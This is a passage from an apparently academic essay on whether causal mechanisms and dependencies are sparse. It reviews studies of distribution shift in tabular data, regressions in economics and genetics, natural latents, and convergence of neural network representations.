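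All three papers focus on tabular data, and two of them explain why images differ. People tend to give the same picture the same label wherever they see it, so $P(Y\mid X)$ rarely changes. Tables often omit causes of $Y$. Liu and colleagues mention diseases whose prevalence depends on unrecorded habits, and they recommend collecting additional features $C$ that make $P(Y\mid X,C)$ more stable across places. A defender of the descriptive position can point out that this amounts to choosing variables until the shift becomes small. A realist will answer that the new feature is a real cause that the table lacked. One could decide between them by checking whether the relation also stays stable in places not used to choose the feature.

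### Causal features in new environments

If the outcome's mechanism never changes and the features include all its direct causes, a model that uses only those causes keeps working however much the other mechanisms change. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether using only causal features helps in practice, on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most of the tasks came from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a collection of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with its own shift.

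Nastl and Hardt used earlier research to sort the features for each task. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider group, the arguably causal features, also included those with a plausible effect on the outcome or with effects in both directions. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal and 17 were at least arguably causal. Past smoking was causal, while obesity was only arguably causal because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain.

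In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were at least as accurate as models with only causal features, up to sampling error, in both familiar and new environments. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome. Accuracy also fell significantly less from familiar to new environments with all the features in seven tasks. It fell less with only causal features just for hospital mortality, where the causal model always predicted the more common outcome. In the five tasks with features that were probably effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments.

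Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated part of the comparison. These are their average accuracies, in percent, for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees:

| Features | Familiar environments | New environments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | 11.3 |
| At least arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | 8.2 |

We can't infer how many mechanisms changed from the poor transfer of causal features. Suppose half of all people have a risk factor for a disease, and 70% of them develop it, compared with 30% of everyone else. The presence of a symptom matches the presence of the disease in 90% of people in the old environment and 80% in the new one. A model that uses only the risk factor is right 70% of the time in both environments. A model that uses both features will go by the symptom when the two disagree, so it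 is right 90% of the time in the old environment and 80% in the new one. It is still the more accurate model after the shift, even though the shift is as sparse as possible, since only the symptom's mechanism changed. The model that uses only the risk factor would be more accurate only if the match fell below 70%. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in their own simulations that causal features gave the best results only when the shift was strong.

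The loss of accuracy also does not measure how many mechanisms changed. In the two-variable example, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X$ is right 85% of the time in the first environment and 88% in the second. The mechanism of $Y$ is the same in both, but the second environment has more cases that are easy to predict.

More direct evidence comes from invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for a set of features such that the outcome's distribution conditional on them is the same in every environment. Nastl and Hardt ran it on six tasks, and it returned causes in only one. In the other five, the outcome's mechanism may have changed between environments, or one of the outcome's causes may have been missing from the data. But the method relies on statistical tests, so in large samples it may also reject a mechanism that changed by a trivial amount.

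Nastl and Hardt suggest that their results will not surprise social scientists. Smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but had much less effect in California, and Nastl and Hardt cite Cartwright's view that causal regularities often hold only within narrow limits. The class-size example shows only that one mechanism differs between two places, not that many do.

Reddy and colleagues explain the results by hidden confounders. A change in one confounder can alter all four of the distributions they tested and make the best prediction depend on the environment. If they are right, a shift that looks dense is sparse, because everything except the hidden cause works as before. But their tests do not establish this, since separate changes in the mechanisms of the features and the outcome would have the same result. They used the language model GPT-4o to generate candidates for the hidden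 causes. One was a state's economic policies, which may affect both household income and the use of food stamps. Measuring such policies and showing that they account for the changes would be much stronger evidence.

### Tracing a shift to particular mechanisms

Some methods are designed to identify which mechanisms changed. *Identifying Causal Mechanism Shifts Under Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (Xia, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes one. It looks for a variable that affects none of the others in any environment, tests whether that variable's mechanism differs between environments, removes the variable, and repeats until none are left. The output is a list of changed mechanisms, which can then be counted.

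Xia and colleagues motivate their method by stating that changes tend to be relatively sparse in applications such as finding faults in factories or comparing healthy people with cancer patients, but they give no count to support this. They tested the method on simulated systems of 20 to 50 variables and on data from ovarian cancer patients at different stages. They also assume there are no hidden confounders. A single change in a hidden confounder could put many variables on the method's list of changed variables.

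Another approach divides the effect of a shift among its sources. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that uses Shapley values to divide a change in a model's performance in this way. A source's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total change when the sources are introduced one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

The same calculation works for other quantities, such as $P(Y=1)$ in the two-variable example. Suppose a new environment raises $P(X=1)$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers $P(Y=1\mid X=1)$ from 0.9 to 0.7. $P(Y=1)$ rises only from 0.55 to 0.60. The change in $P(X)$ adds 0.21 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.18. The change in the mechanism of $Y$ has a Shapley value of $-0.13$. A researcher who looked only at the total of 0.05 would conclude that hardly anything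 had changed. But whether a small Shapley value counts as a real change or as noise again depends on the threshold, and the same two changes would have different Shapley values for a different target, such as a model's accuracy.

### Countries as environments

*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* comes closer to counting the mechanisms that change between natural environments. It fits a Bayesian model to the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022, with countries as environments, and infers the latent variables and which of their mechanisms changed in each country. The latent variables it finds resemble economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, with arrows from the first two to the third.

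The model's sparse prior gives each mechanism an average probability of 10% of differing from the baseline in a given country. With three latent variables, about 73% of countries should therefore have no changed mechanism. The prior has the same weight as data from ten countries, with the mechanism changed in one of them, so clear evidence of frequent changes would outweigh it. If a mechanism had definitely changed in 30 out of 60 countries, for example, the estimated frequency would be $(1+30)/(10+60)$, or 44%.

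The minimum size for a change probably matters more. The model allows a mechanism to change only if the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at least about 0.1 for every combination of values of its causes. A probability of 0.50, for example, has to rise to about 0.71 or fall to about 0.29. The change in the third environment of the two-variable example would not count, because it occurs for only one value of the cause. The paper reports that without this minimum, the model "often hallucinated extra interventions when fit to data". One can check that the extra changes are errors when the data are simulated, but in a survey of real countries they could be small, real differences.

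The model also infers the variables, together with the changes, and its prior favours latent variables whose mechanisms rarely change. It assumes that the same attitudes lead to the same answers in every country, so if people in two countries understand a question differently, the model has to treat this as a change in the latent variables. The study therefore cannot show that countries differ sparsely in variables chosen for other reasons. It does improve the hypothesis by restating it as "interventions with non-negligible effects are sparse", which large samples do not automatically refute.

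### What a count would involve

None of the studies above counts the changed mechanisms across a broad set of natural shifts that nobody selected by size or type. Census data would allow such a count. The questionnaire fixes the variables, and each state in each year could be an environment. For each pair of environments, researchers could report what share of the total divergence comes from each mechanism.

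Choosing the causal graph would be the hardest part. In the diabetes task, 13 of the 25 features were only arguably causal, often because the disease also affects them. A graph without cycles cannot include both directions of influence. Researchers could repeat the count for every graph that experts consider plausible and see whether the answer changes. They would also need to compare the causal graphs with other factorizations of the same data, as in the two-variable example, because shifts that were equally sparse under every factorization would not support the hypothesis.

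If a few mechanisms accounted for most of the divergence in most pairs, but only in the causal graphs, realists would have the kind of evidence they now lack. If the divergence were spread evenly across mechanisms, that would count against sparse shifts in these variables, unless someone could identify and measure a hidden cause behind it. The answer might also differ between kinds of environments. In the data of Liu and colleagues, moving between places mostly changed the relation between features and outcome, while moving from 2010 to 2017 mostly changed the features. That is only one comparison over time, but if the pattern held, which mechanisms are stable would depend on whether one compares places or years, as the relational position predicts.

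## Sparse and dense dependence in economics and genetics

The studies of census and hospital data bear mainly on how many mechanisms change between environments. Economists and geneticists have asked more directly about sparse interactions, that is, whether an outcome depends on a few variables or on very many. Most of their evidence comes from regression, which predicts an outcome $y$ from a weighted sum of predictors:

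$$y=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\cdots+\beta_kx_k+\text{noise}$$

The model is sparse if most of the coefficients $\beta_i$ are zero, and dense if most are not. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest squared errors, but with many predictors and few observations it fits noise in the sample. One remedy is the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so drops many predictors by setting their coefficients to exactly zero. Another is shrinkage, which keeps every predictor but pulls the coefficients towards zero. A researcher who uses the lasso has already assumed sparsity, so a short list of predictors does not show that the outcome depends on few variables.

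### Letting the data choose

In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) used a method that allows both remedies. Each coefficient is nonzero with probability $q$, and the nonzero ones come from a Gaussian distribution whose variance is also estimated. A low $q$ means a sparse model, and a low variance means strong shrinkage. The prior on $q$ is uniform. They applied the method to six well-known data sets.

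| Outcome | Possible predictors | Observations | What the data favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 | Intermediate, $q$ near 0.23 |
| Economic growth of countries | 60 | 90 | Dense |
| Return on US shares over Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | Slightly dense, little information |
| Returns of individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | Intermediate |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Sparse |
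| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | Dense |

Only the murder rates clearly favoured a sparse model. The square of income appeared in 65% of the models sampled for the murder rates, and nearly all the other controls appeared rarely. For industrial production, the best models used about 30 of the 130 predictors, but the data did not determine which 30, probably in part because many predictors carry similar information. Except for the murder rates, models with at most five or ten predictors generally forecast new observations less well than an average over models of all sizes.

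In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) examined an earlier draft and objected that the method itself favours dense models. They added two columns of random numbers to five of the data sets. The method included these columns in only 1.6% and 3.9% of its sampled models for the murder rates, but in 71% and 48% of those for the return on US shares over Treasury bills. A coefficient close to zero predicts almost the same outcomes as a coefficient of zero, so the method often keeps a useless predictor and gives it a tiny weight.

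Fava and Lopes then replaced the Gaussian distribution with a fatter-tailed one. In the data on court rulings, the number of predictors included more than half the time fell from 106 to 30. For industrial production, it was 7 out of 130. They agree with Giannone and colleagues that nobody should assume economic data are sparse without evidence, and they do not conclude that the data are sparse. But their results show that the number of relevant predictors depends heavily on how one treats very small effects, much as the number of changed mechanisms depended on the threshold for a change. The comparison of forecasts is firmer evidence because it does not require deciding whether a tiny coefficient is zero.

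Other studies also have mixed results. *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models* (2023) finds signs that a few individual predictors matter in addition to a dense common component. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) finds that whether sparse or dense models forecast better depends on the data and their transformation, the number of predictors and the scoring method.

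### How coding changes the count

Suppose four regions have average outcomes of 0, 0, 0 and 1. A regression usually takes one region as the baseline and gives each of the others a coefficient equal to its difference from the baseline.

| Baseline | Constant | Coefficients of the other regions | Nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First region | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Last region | 1 | −1, −1, −1 | 3 |

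Both versions describe the same four averages, and ordinary least squares gives the same predictions with either. The lasso gives different predictions because it penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 1 in the first version and 3 in the second.

Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, point out that a baseline picked at random will usually give a sparse model if most categories have the same effect, as three of the four regions do here. But they also consider an age effect that jumps at a threshold. Suppose there is a category for every year of age from 20 to 79, and the outcome is 0 below 50 and 1 from 50 on. Thirty coefficients are then nonzero whichever year is the baseline, while a model with a single variable for "50 or older" would need only one.

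Someone who already knows a model's true coefficients can always redefine the variables to make the model sparse, so Giannone and colleagues hold that asking whether a model is sparse makes sense only for variables chosen in advance. But Kolesár and colleagues prove that a random rotation of the predictors almost never gives even an approximately sparse model. With $p$ predictors, the probability falls roughly as $p^{-p/4}$, which is below $10^{-21}$ for $p=50$. If models in the usual variables did turn out to be sparse, chance would be a poor explanation. A realist could offer a better one, and so could someone who attributes the sparsity to the modeler's choices.

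Kolesár and colleagues reanalysed three studies that estimate the effect of one variable while controlling for hundreds of others. They changed the coding of the controls in ways that make no difference to ordinary least squares. In a study of whether the deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers, this moved the estimate from 0.55 to values between 0.24 and 0.66, a range of more than three standard errors. In a study of abortion and crime, the controls include squares and products of other variables, and the result depends on where one sets each variable's zero point before multiplying. Moving the zero points changed the estimated effect on violent crime from −0.24 to 0.11. In a study of moral values and voting, changing the baseline categories moved the estimates by only a third to a half of a standard error.

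They also tested whether the controls were sparse. If a few controls are enough, the lasso should fit the data almost as well as ordinary least squares with every control, and the two methods should agree on the main effect up to sampling error. With the original coding, at least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in these studies. For five of them, at least one test rejected it in every coding they tried.

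The murder rates are among the seven outcomes. A test did not reject the hypothesis that only a few controls predict the murder rate, which agrees with Giannone and colleagues. But a test did reject the same hypothesis about the abortion rate, the supposed cause. The same controls can therefore give a sparse model of one variable and a dense model of another.

### Sparse causes and dense regressions

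A regression coefficient need not correspond to a causal arrow. Suppose a hidden factor $f$, such as the state of the economy, affects an outcome and $k$ predictors. Each of these observed variables equals $f$ plus its own independent noise, and $f$ and all the noise terms have variance 1. Every observed variable has exactly one direct cause in the graph, and none affects another. Yet the best linear prediction of the outcome gives every predictor the coefficient

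$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Each coefficient is 0.1 with nine predictors and 0.01 with 99. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) proves more generally that when a few common factors drive the data, the regression on the observed predictors becomes dense. If someone measured $f$ and added it to the regression, its coefficient would be 1 and all the others would be 0.

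The dense regressions in the economic data are therefore compatible with a sparse causal graph that includes unmeasured factors. Conversely, a sparse regression can conceal many causes. The temperature of a room has many causes, but someone with an accurate thermometer in the room hardly needs any other predictor.

### Many small genetic effects

Genetics has a similar gap between direct causes and predictors. In *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (2017), Boyle, Li and Pritchard argued that the DNA variants associated with traits such as height are spread across most of the genome and nearly all have very small effects. They proposed that a limited number of core genes affect a trait directly, and that most other genes active in the relevant cells affect it indirectly, because genes regulate one another.

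An example with invented numbers shows how few arrows this requires. Suppose one core gene affects a trait, every gene has three direct regulators, and each arrow passes on half of any change. If no two paths overlap, there are 9,840 genes within eight steps upstream of the core gene. Suppose also that each gene has a DNA variant that changes its activity by the same typical amount, independently of the others. A variant $d$ steps upstream then contributes $1/4^d$ as much variance to the trait as the core gene's own variant, and the $3^d$ variants at that distance together contribute $(3/4)^d$ as much. Over all eight steps, the upstream genes account for 73% of the genetic variance.

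A regression of this trait on DNA variants would have 9,841 nonzero coefficients, most of them too small to detect in an ordinary sample, while a regression on gene activity would have only one. The many small effects that geneticists find are therefore compatible with sparse interactions between genes. They aren't evidence for sparse interactions, though, because a network in which every gene regulated every other could also spread small effects across the genome.

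### Perturbing single genes

Experiments that switch genes off or change their activity can separate these possibilities better than comparisons between people. But counting the genes that respond would overstate the number of changed mechanisms, because changing one gene can also affect others downstream. Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, instead looked for sparse changes in latent variables, each meant to represent a biological process.

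Their model is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a cell's measurements into a few latent variables and reconstructs the measurements from those variables. Under its prior, a perturbation is unlikely to shift any given latent variable. With 100 different perturbations, the prior probability of such a shift is about 1% on average. They trained the model on leukemia cells in which experimenters had perturbed one or two of 112 genes, and held out 30 perturbations for testing. In the table, lower scores are better, and the two columns use different measures.

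| Model | Score on familiar perturbations | Score on new perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder, no information about perturbations | 717.00 | 776.26 |
| Any perturbation may shift every latent variable | 715.69 | 777.87 |
| Earlier model with a sparsity penalty | 715.66 | 776.02 |
| New model with a sparse prior | 716.30 | 775.33 |

The sparse prior improved the score on new perturbations by 0.93, or 0.12%, over the standard autoencoder. This gain is small, but it is larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.1, and part of the score reflects noise that no model could predict. A more telling comparison is with the model without sparsity, which did slightly better than the sparse model on familiar perturbations but worse than even the standard autoencoder on new ones. We would expect this if sparsity helped the network learn something that also applies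 to new perturbations.

In a larger experiment, Lopez and colleagues held out whole biological pathways one at a time, and the new model did best in most cases. But both tests used perturbations with strong effects. For the larger one, Lopez and colleagues kept 683 perturbations from an experiment that targeted about ten thousand genes. They report that the advantage of sparse models shrinks when perturbations have small effects, so the gain may not extend to a typical gene.

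Lopez and colleagues also did not test whether new perturbations shift few latent variables. When they adapted the trained models to a new perturbation, they did not require its shifts to be sparse. They then measured how well each model fitted the new cells, and a representation can help a model fit them without matching separate parts of the cell.

They have doubts about the assumption themselves, since each perturbation appeared to affect several latent variables. A perturbation may directly disturb only a small part of a cell, but experimenters often measure the cell hours or days later, after feedback has spread the disturbance to other pathways. Measuring at several times might show whether the change began sparsely. If it did, whether the perturbation counts as sparse would depend on when experimenters measured the cell.

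### The bet on sparsity

Statisticians also have an argument for sparse methods that does not depend on finding sparsity in the data. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman named it the "bet on sparsity" in 2001. If few coefficients are nonzero, methods like the lasso can estimate them efficiently, but if many are, no method can recover the model without a large amount of data for each coefficient. They therefore recommend using a method that works in the sparse case. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in his comment on *Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis*, compares this to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because of the potential gain, not because of evidence that God exists.

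The comparison is apt because the bet is no evidence that the world is sparse. Someone who thought only one problem in ten was sparse would have the same reason to take the bet, since on this argument no method would do well on the other nine anyway.

But dense problems are hopeless only if the aim is to recover each coefficient. In the example with the hidden factor and 99 predictors, estimating every coefficient of 0.01 would take a great deal of data. The plain average of the predictors, however, follows the factor almost perfectly, so it predicts the outcome about as well as anything could. Dense models with shrinkage did well in several of the economic data sets for similar reasons. The benefit of betting on sparsity can also be small. Kolesár and colleagues calculate that, with a fifth as many controls as observations, correctly assuming sparsity reduces the standard error by only about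 11% under standard conditions.

Gelman (2013) had already objected that in the social sciences he works on, no effect is exactly zero. Older people know more older people, for instance, and with enough data the size of this difference would vary between men and women and from city to city. He argues that such settings have no short list of true causes to recover. He still uses sparse models because they can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable, which are reasons to prefer a sparse description whether or not the world is sparse.

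A reader of Gelman's post replied that randomized experiments would be uninformative if everything affected everything, since they rely on some effects being exactly zero. Like Weinberger and colleagues' argument from the success of causal inference, this is a reason to think that particular arrows are absent, such as a direct one from the coin toss to the patient's health, but not that most possible arrows are absent.

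The success of sparse methods could be evidence about the world if researchers compared them with dense methods on the same problems, as Giannone and colleagues did. The number of published sparse models is much weaker evidence, because researchers who always use sparse methods will publish sparse models even where many predictors matter. In Giannone and colleagues' simulations, the lasso selected far too few predictors when all 100 mattered.

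## What follows for learners that converge on the same abstractions

Agreement between learners who don't share a method would be stronger evidence about the world than the number of published sparse models. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI researcher John Wentworth, predicts that a wide variety of minds in the same environment, human or artificial, will come to use approximately the same concepts. His reason is a version of physical locality. Most details of a system make no difference far away, so only a short summary matters there, and he expects minds to learn these summaries. For example, a gas affects distant things through its temperature and pressure, but hardly ever through the position of one molecule.

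If learners converge on the same abstractions, a realist can argue that those abstractions come from the environment. But the learners might also agree because they started from the same variables or can act on the world in the same ways.

### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob. Each explains two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, with latent variables of their own, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. The theorem has three conditions:

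1. Agreement: both agents assign the same joint distribution $P(X_1,X_2)$ to the observables.
2. Mediation: in each agent's model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that agent's latent.
3. Redundancy: either part alone determines Alice's latent, so $\Lambda^A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

It follows that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever latent Bob uses.

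The exact version has a short proof. Since the agents agree about the observables, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal in Bob's model too. Given any value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore leaves only one possible value for Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other. No other mediating latent has this guarantee, because Bob could use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as his latent, and Alice's latent is a function of each alone only if it satisfies redundancy.

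Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. Alice can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk, and given the temperature, the two states are approximately independent. The temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent. If Bob has a quite different theory that accounts for everything the chunks have in common, his latents must nearly determine the temperature.

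Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines. In the first environment of the earlier two-variable example, all four combinations of $X$ and $Y$ occur, so only a constant can be computed both from $X$ alone and from $Y$ alone. Conditioning on a constant leaves $X$ and $Y$ dependent, so there is no exact natural latent. Alice could use $X$ itself, which satisfies mediation, but someone who sees only $Y$ would still lack 0.60 of the 1 bit of information in $X$.

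The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, though the agents' predictions must still agree exactly. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate these errors with a coin whose bias is unknown, every value being equally likely beforehand. Someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in the first. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority side. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

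However, "a function of" is a weak relation. Suppose Alice's latent is a single bit. Bob might store a random bit and a second bit that records whether the random one differs from Alice's. Neither of his bits alone carries information about hers, but together they determine it. The theorem allows arbitrarily complicated functions, and Sutter and colleagues showed how little we can learn about a neural network from such maps.

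Wentworth and Lorell expect learners to represent natural latents more directly, though they offer intuitions for this, not theorems. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediating latent can have, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to store it and nothing else. It also contains all the information that both parts share redundantly, so it is useful to a learner that cannot rely on any single input. In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner criticized Wentworth's earlier work for lacking a proof that learners would use the abstractions it defines. The newer theorem shows when one can translate between two agents' latents, but not which latents a learner will acquire.

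### A shared division into parts

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the observables into parts in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial, and a four-bit example shows why. Let $S$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ be independent fair coin tosses, and let the world consist of two copies of $S$ and the noise bits $N_1$ and $N_2$.

| First part | Second part | Natural latent |
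|---|---|---|
| $S$ and $N_1$ | Copy of $S$ and $N_2$ | $S$ |
| $S$ and its copy | $N_1$ and $N_2$ | A constant |
| $S$ and $N_1$ | $N_2$ and the parity of $S$, its copy and $N_1$ | $N_1$ |

In the first row, each part alone determines $S$, and the parts are independent given $S$. In the second row, the parts are already independent, so there is no dependence for a latent to explain. An agent who grouped the bits this way would have no reason to form the concept $S$.

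The third row changes the variables as well as the grouping. The parity is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. The two copies of $S$ cancel, so the parity always equals $N_1$. The new bits determine the original four, but the natural latent is now a bit that counted as noise in the first row. An agent who used the first division and one who used the third would make the same predictions about all four bits, yet their abstractions would be statistically independent.

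Locality is the obvious reason to prefer the first division. Wentworth and Lorell "typically picture" the parts as separated in space or time, although the mathematics does not require it. Suppose $S$ and $N_1$ are in one room and the copy and $N_2$ are in another. The second division then groups bits from different rooms, and the third requires a device that combines readings from both. An agent's sensors and limbs also occupy particular places, which gives it another reason to start with parts that are close together.

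But locality doesn't determine where one part ends and the next begins. If the four bits lie in a row in the order $S$, copy of $S$, $N_1$, $N_2$, a cut after the first bit makes $S$ the natural latent, while a cut after the second leaves only a constant, even though both cuts keep neighboring bits together within each part. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate can look for parts of the world that have natural latents and name those. This would help Alice and Bob find the first cut, but they would still need locality or some other restriction on the search to exclude the parity division, which also has a natural latent.

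Locality helps even less with prices or national products, and quantum theory alone may not fix a unique division into parts. The theorem therefore supports the realist only where the world supplies a division that both agents have reason to use, as it does with separate chunks of gas. Where the modeler chooses the division, two agents may share natural latents only because they started from the same description.

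### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence that learners converge comes from neural networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three co-authors proposed that networks trained with different goals and on different kinds of data converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for that input. Huh and his co-authors gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that the two kinds of model had more similar representations when the models were more capable. Wentworth and Lorell cite this result as evidence that concepts converge in practice.

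There are several ways to compare representations. Neighbour overlap, a local measure, takes, say, the ten images that a vision model represents as closest to a given image, and counts how many of their captions are among the ten that a language model represents as closest to the given image's caption. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. It equals 1 if the two representations are the same apart from rotation and overall scale.

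In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size can inflate these scores. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA between unrelated representations rises as the layers get wider. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of an accidental match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the pairing of images and captions and recomputing the best match each time. They counted a score as similarity only if it exceeded a level that shuffled pairs would rarely reach.

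Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images and captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The researchers conclude that only local neighbourhoods converge, which they describe as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it.

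The correction may itself have removed the global trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest where a layer's outputs vary in many directions. When one corrects the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level largely set the threshold, even if the best match occurs elsewhere. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size within four families of models:

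| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in the Pythia family, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either middle or final, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". Two of the families have only three sizes each, so their correlations are weak evidence in either direction.

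Neighbour overlap also depends on the experimenter's choices. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between overlap and model size when they prepared the data as Huh and his co-authors had, which includes clipping extreme values, and −0.92 without the clipping. The number of images also matters. With 256 images, vision and language models typically shared 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 3.9% expected by chance. With 16,384 images, they shared 0.85%, compared with 0.06% by chance. At least part of the fall occurs because the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer together than the ten nearest of 256, so matching them requires finer distinctions. The overlap stayed nearly constant when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images.

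*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models converge on which items belong together, at every scale, and much less on distances, so the important difference is not between local and global structure. The paper compares models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. After the correction Gröger and colleagues used, more capable models still shared more links, but the trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the overlap between trees mostly repeats the local result.

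A larger problem for using these measures to settle where sparsity comes from is that two learners can match perfectly on every measure in this debate and still use different variables. Suppose one network represents the two masses on springs by their positions, and another by their sum and difference. Apart from overall scale, the second representation is a rotation of the first, so all the neighbours are the same, CKA is exactly 1, and the spanning trees coincide. But only the first network's variables interact.

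In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a related objection from the philosophy of mind. A state that responds to dogs also responds to the light that dogs reflect, and perhaps to a horse seen in fog. Correlation alone cannot determine which of these the state represents, and finding a similar state in a second network doesn't help. They think the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to examine how the rest of the network uses a state, as well as what causes it.

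### Shared architecture and shared data

Networks might resemble one another because people build them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained versions that had random parameters.

| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
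| Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained models scored higher on similarity than the trained ones, so training made the models less alike. Even transformers with random weights, the kind of network all these language models use, process the same text in similar ways. A high similarity score between two language models is therefore not evidence that they have learned the same thing about the world. Chance probably raises these scores, because they lack Gröger and colleagues' correction and 800 problems are few compared with the width of the layers. But the trained and untrained models have the same widths, so width alone would not explain the difference.

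Usama and Chang also found that similarity between models depends on the stage of processing. They divided each network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also slightly more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. If models converged because they represented the world accurately, we would expect them to be more alike on the problems they solved.

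Shared data is another rival explanation. Usama and Chang cite 2025 work by Zeyu Li and three co-authors, who found that overlap between models' data sets and tasks makes their representations similar. Comparing a vision model with a language model avoids some of this overlap, because images and text are very different inputs. But people wrote the captions and chose what to mention. If a vision model and a language model both group pictures of dogs together, the grouping may reflect a division in nature, or both models may have learned from people who cared about dogs. A defender of the descriptive position would expect models to converge for the second reason.

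The training method also matters. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct data. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances, or even on neighbours, to within the chosen tolerance, however large the training sample, because each run's result still depended partly on its random starting point. With a small added penalty on large parameters, runs agreed reliably once the samples were large enough. The data were of the same kind in both cases, so this agreement came from the penalty. Results were mixed in larger image networks, where runs without the penalty sometimes agreed on neighbours when the theory predicted they would not.

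An experiment with world models is better evidence that the environment can make learners more alike. A world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models in five simulated environments. Each model used one of several existing vision networks, which stayed fixed, to convert camera images into features, and a predictor of the same design to forecast the next features. The neighbour overlap between predictors usually started lower than the overlap between the vision networks feeding them and then often rose with training, so the predictors' similarity did not come only from the vision networks.

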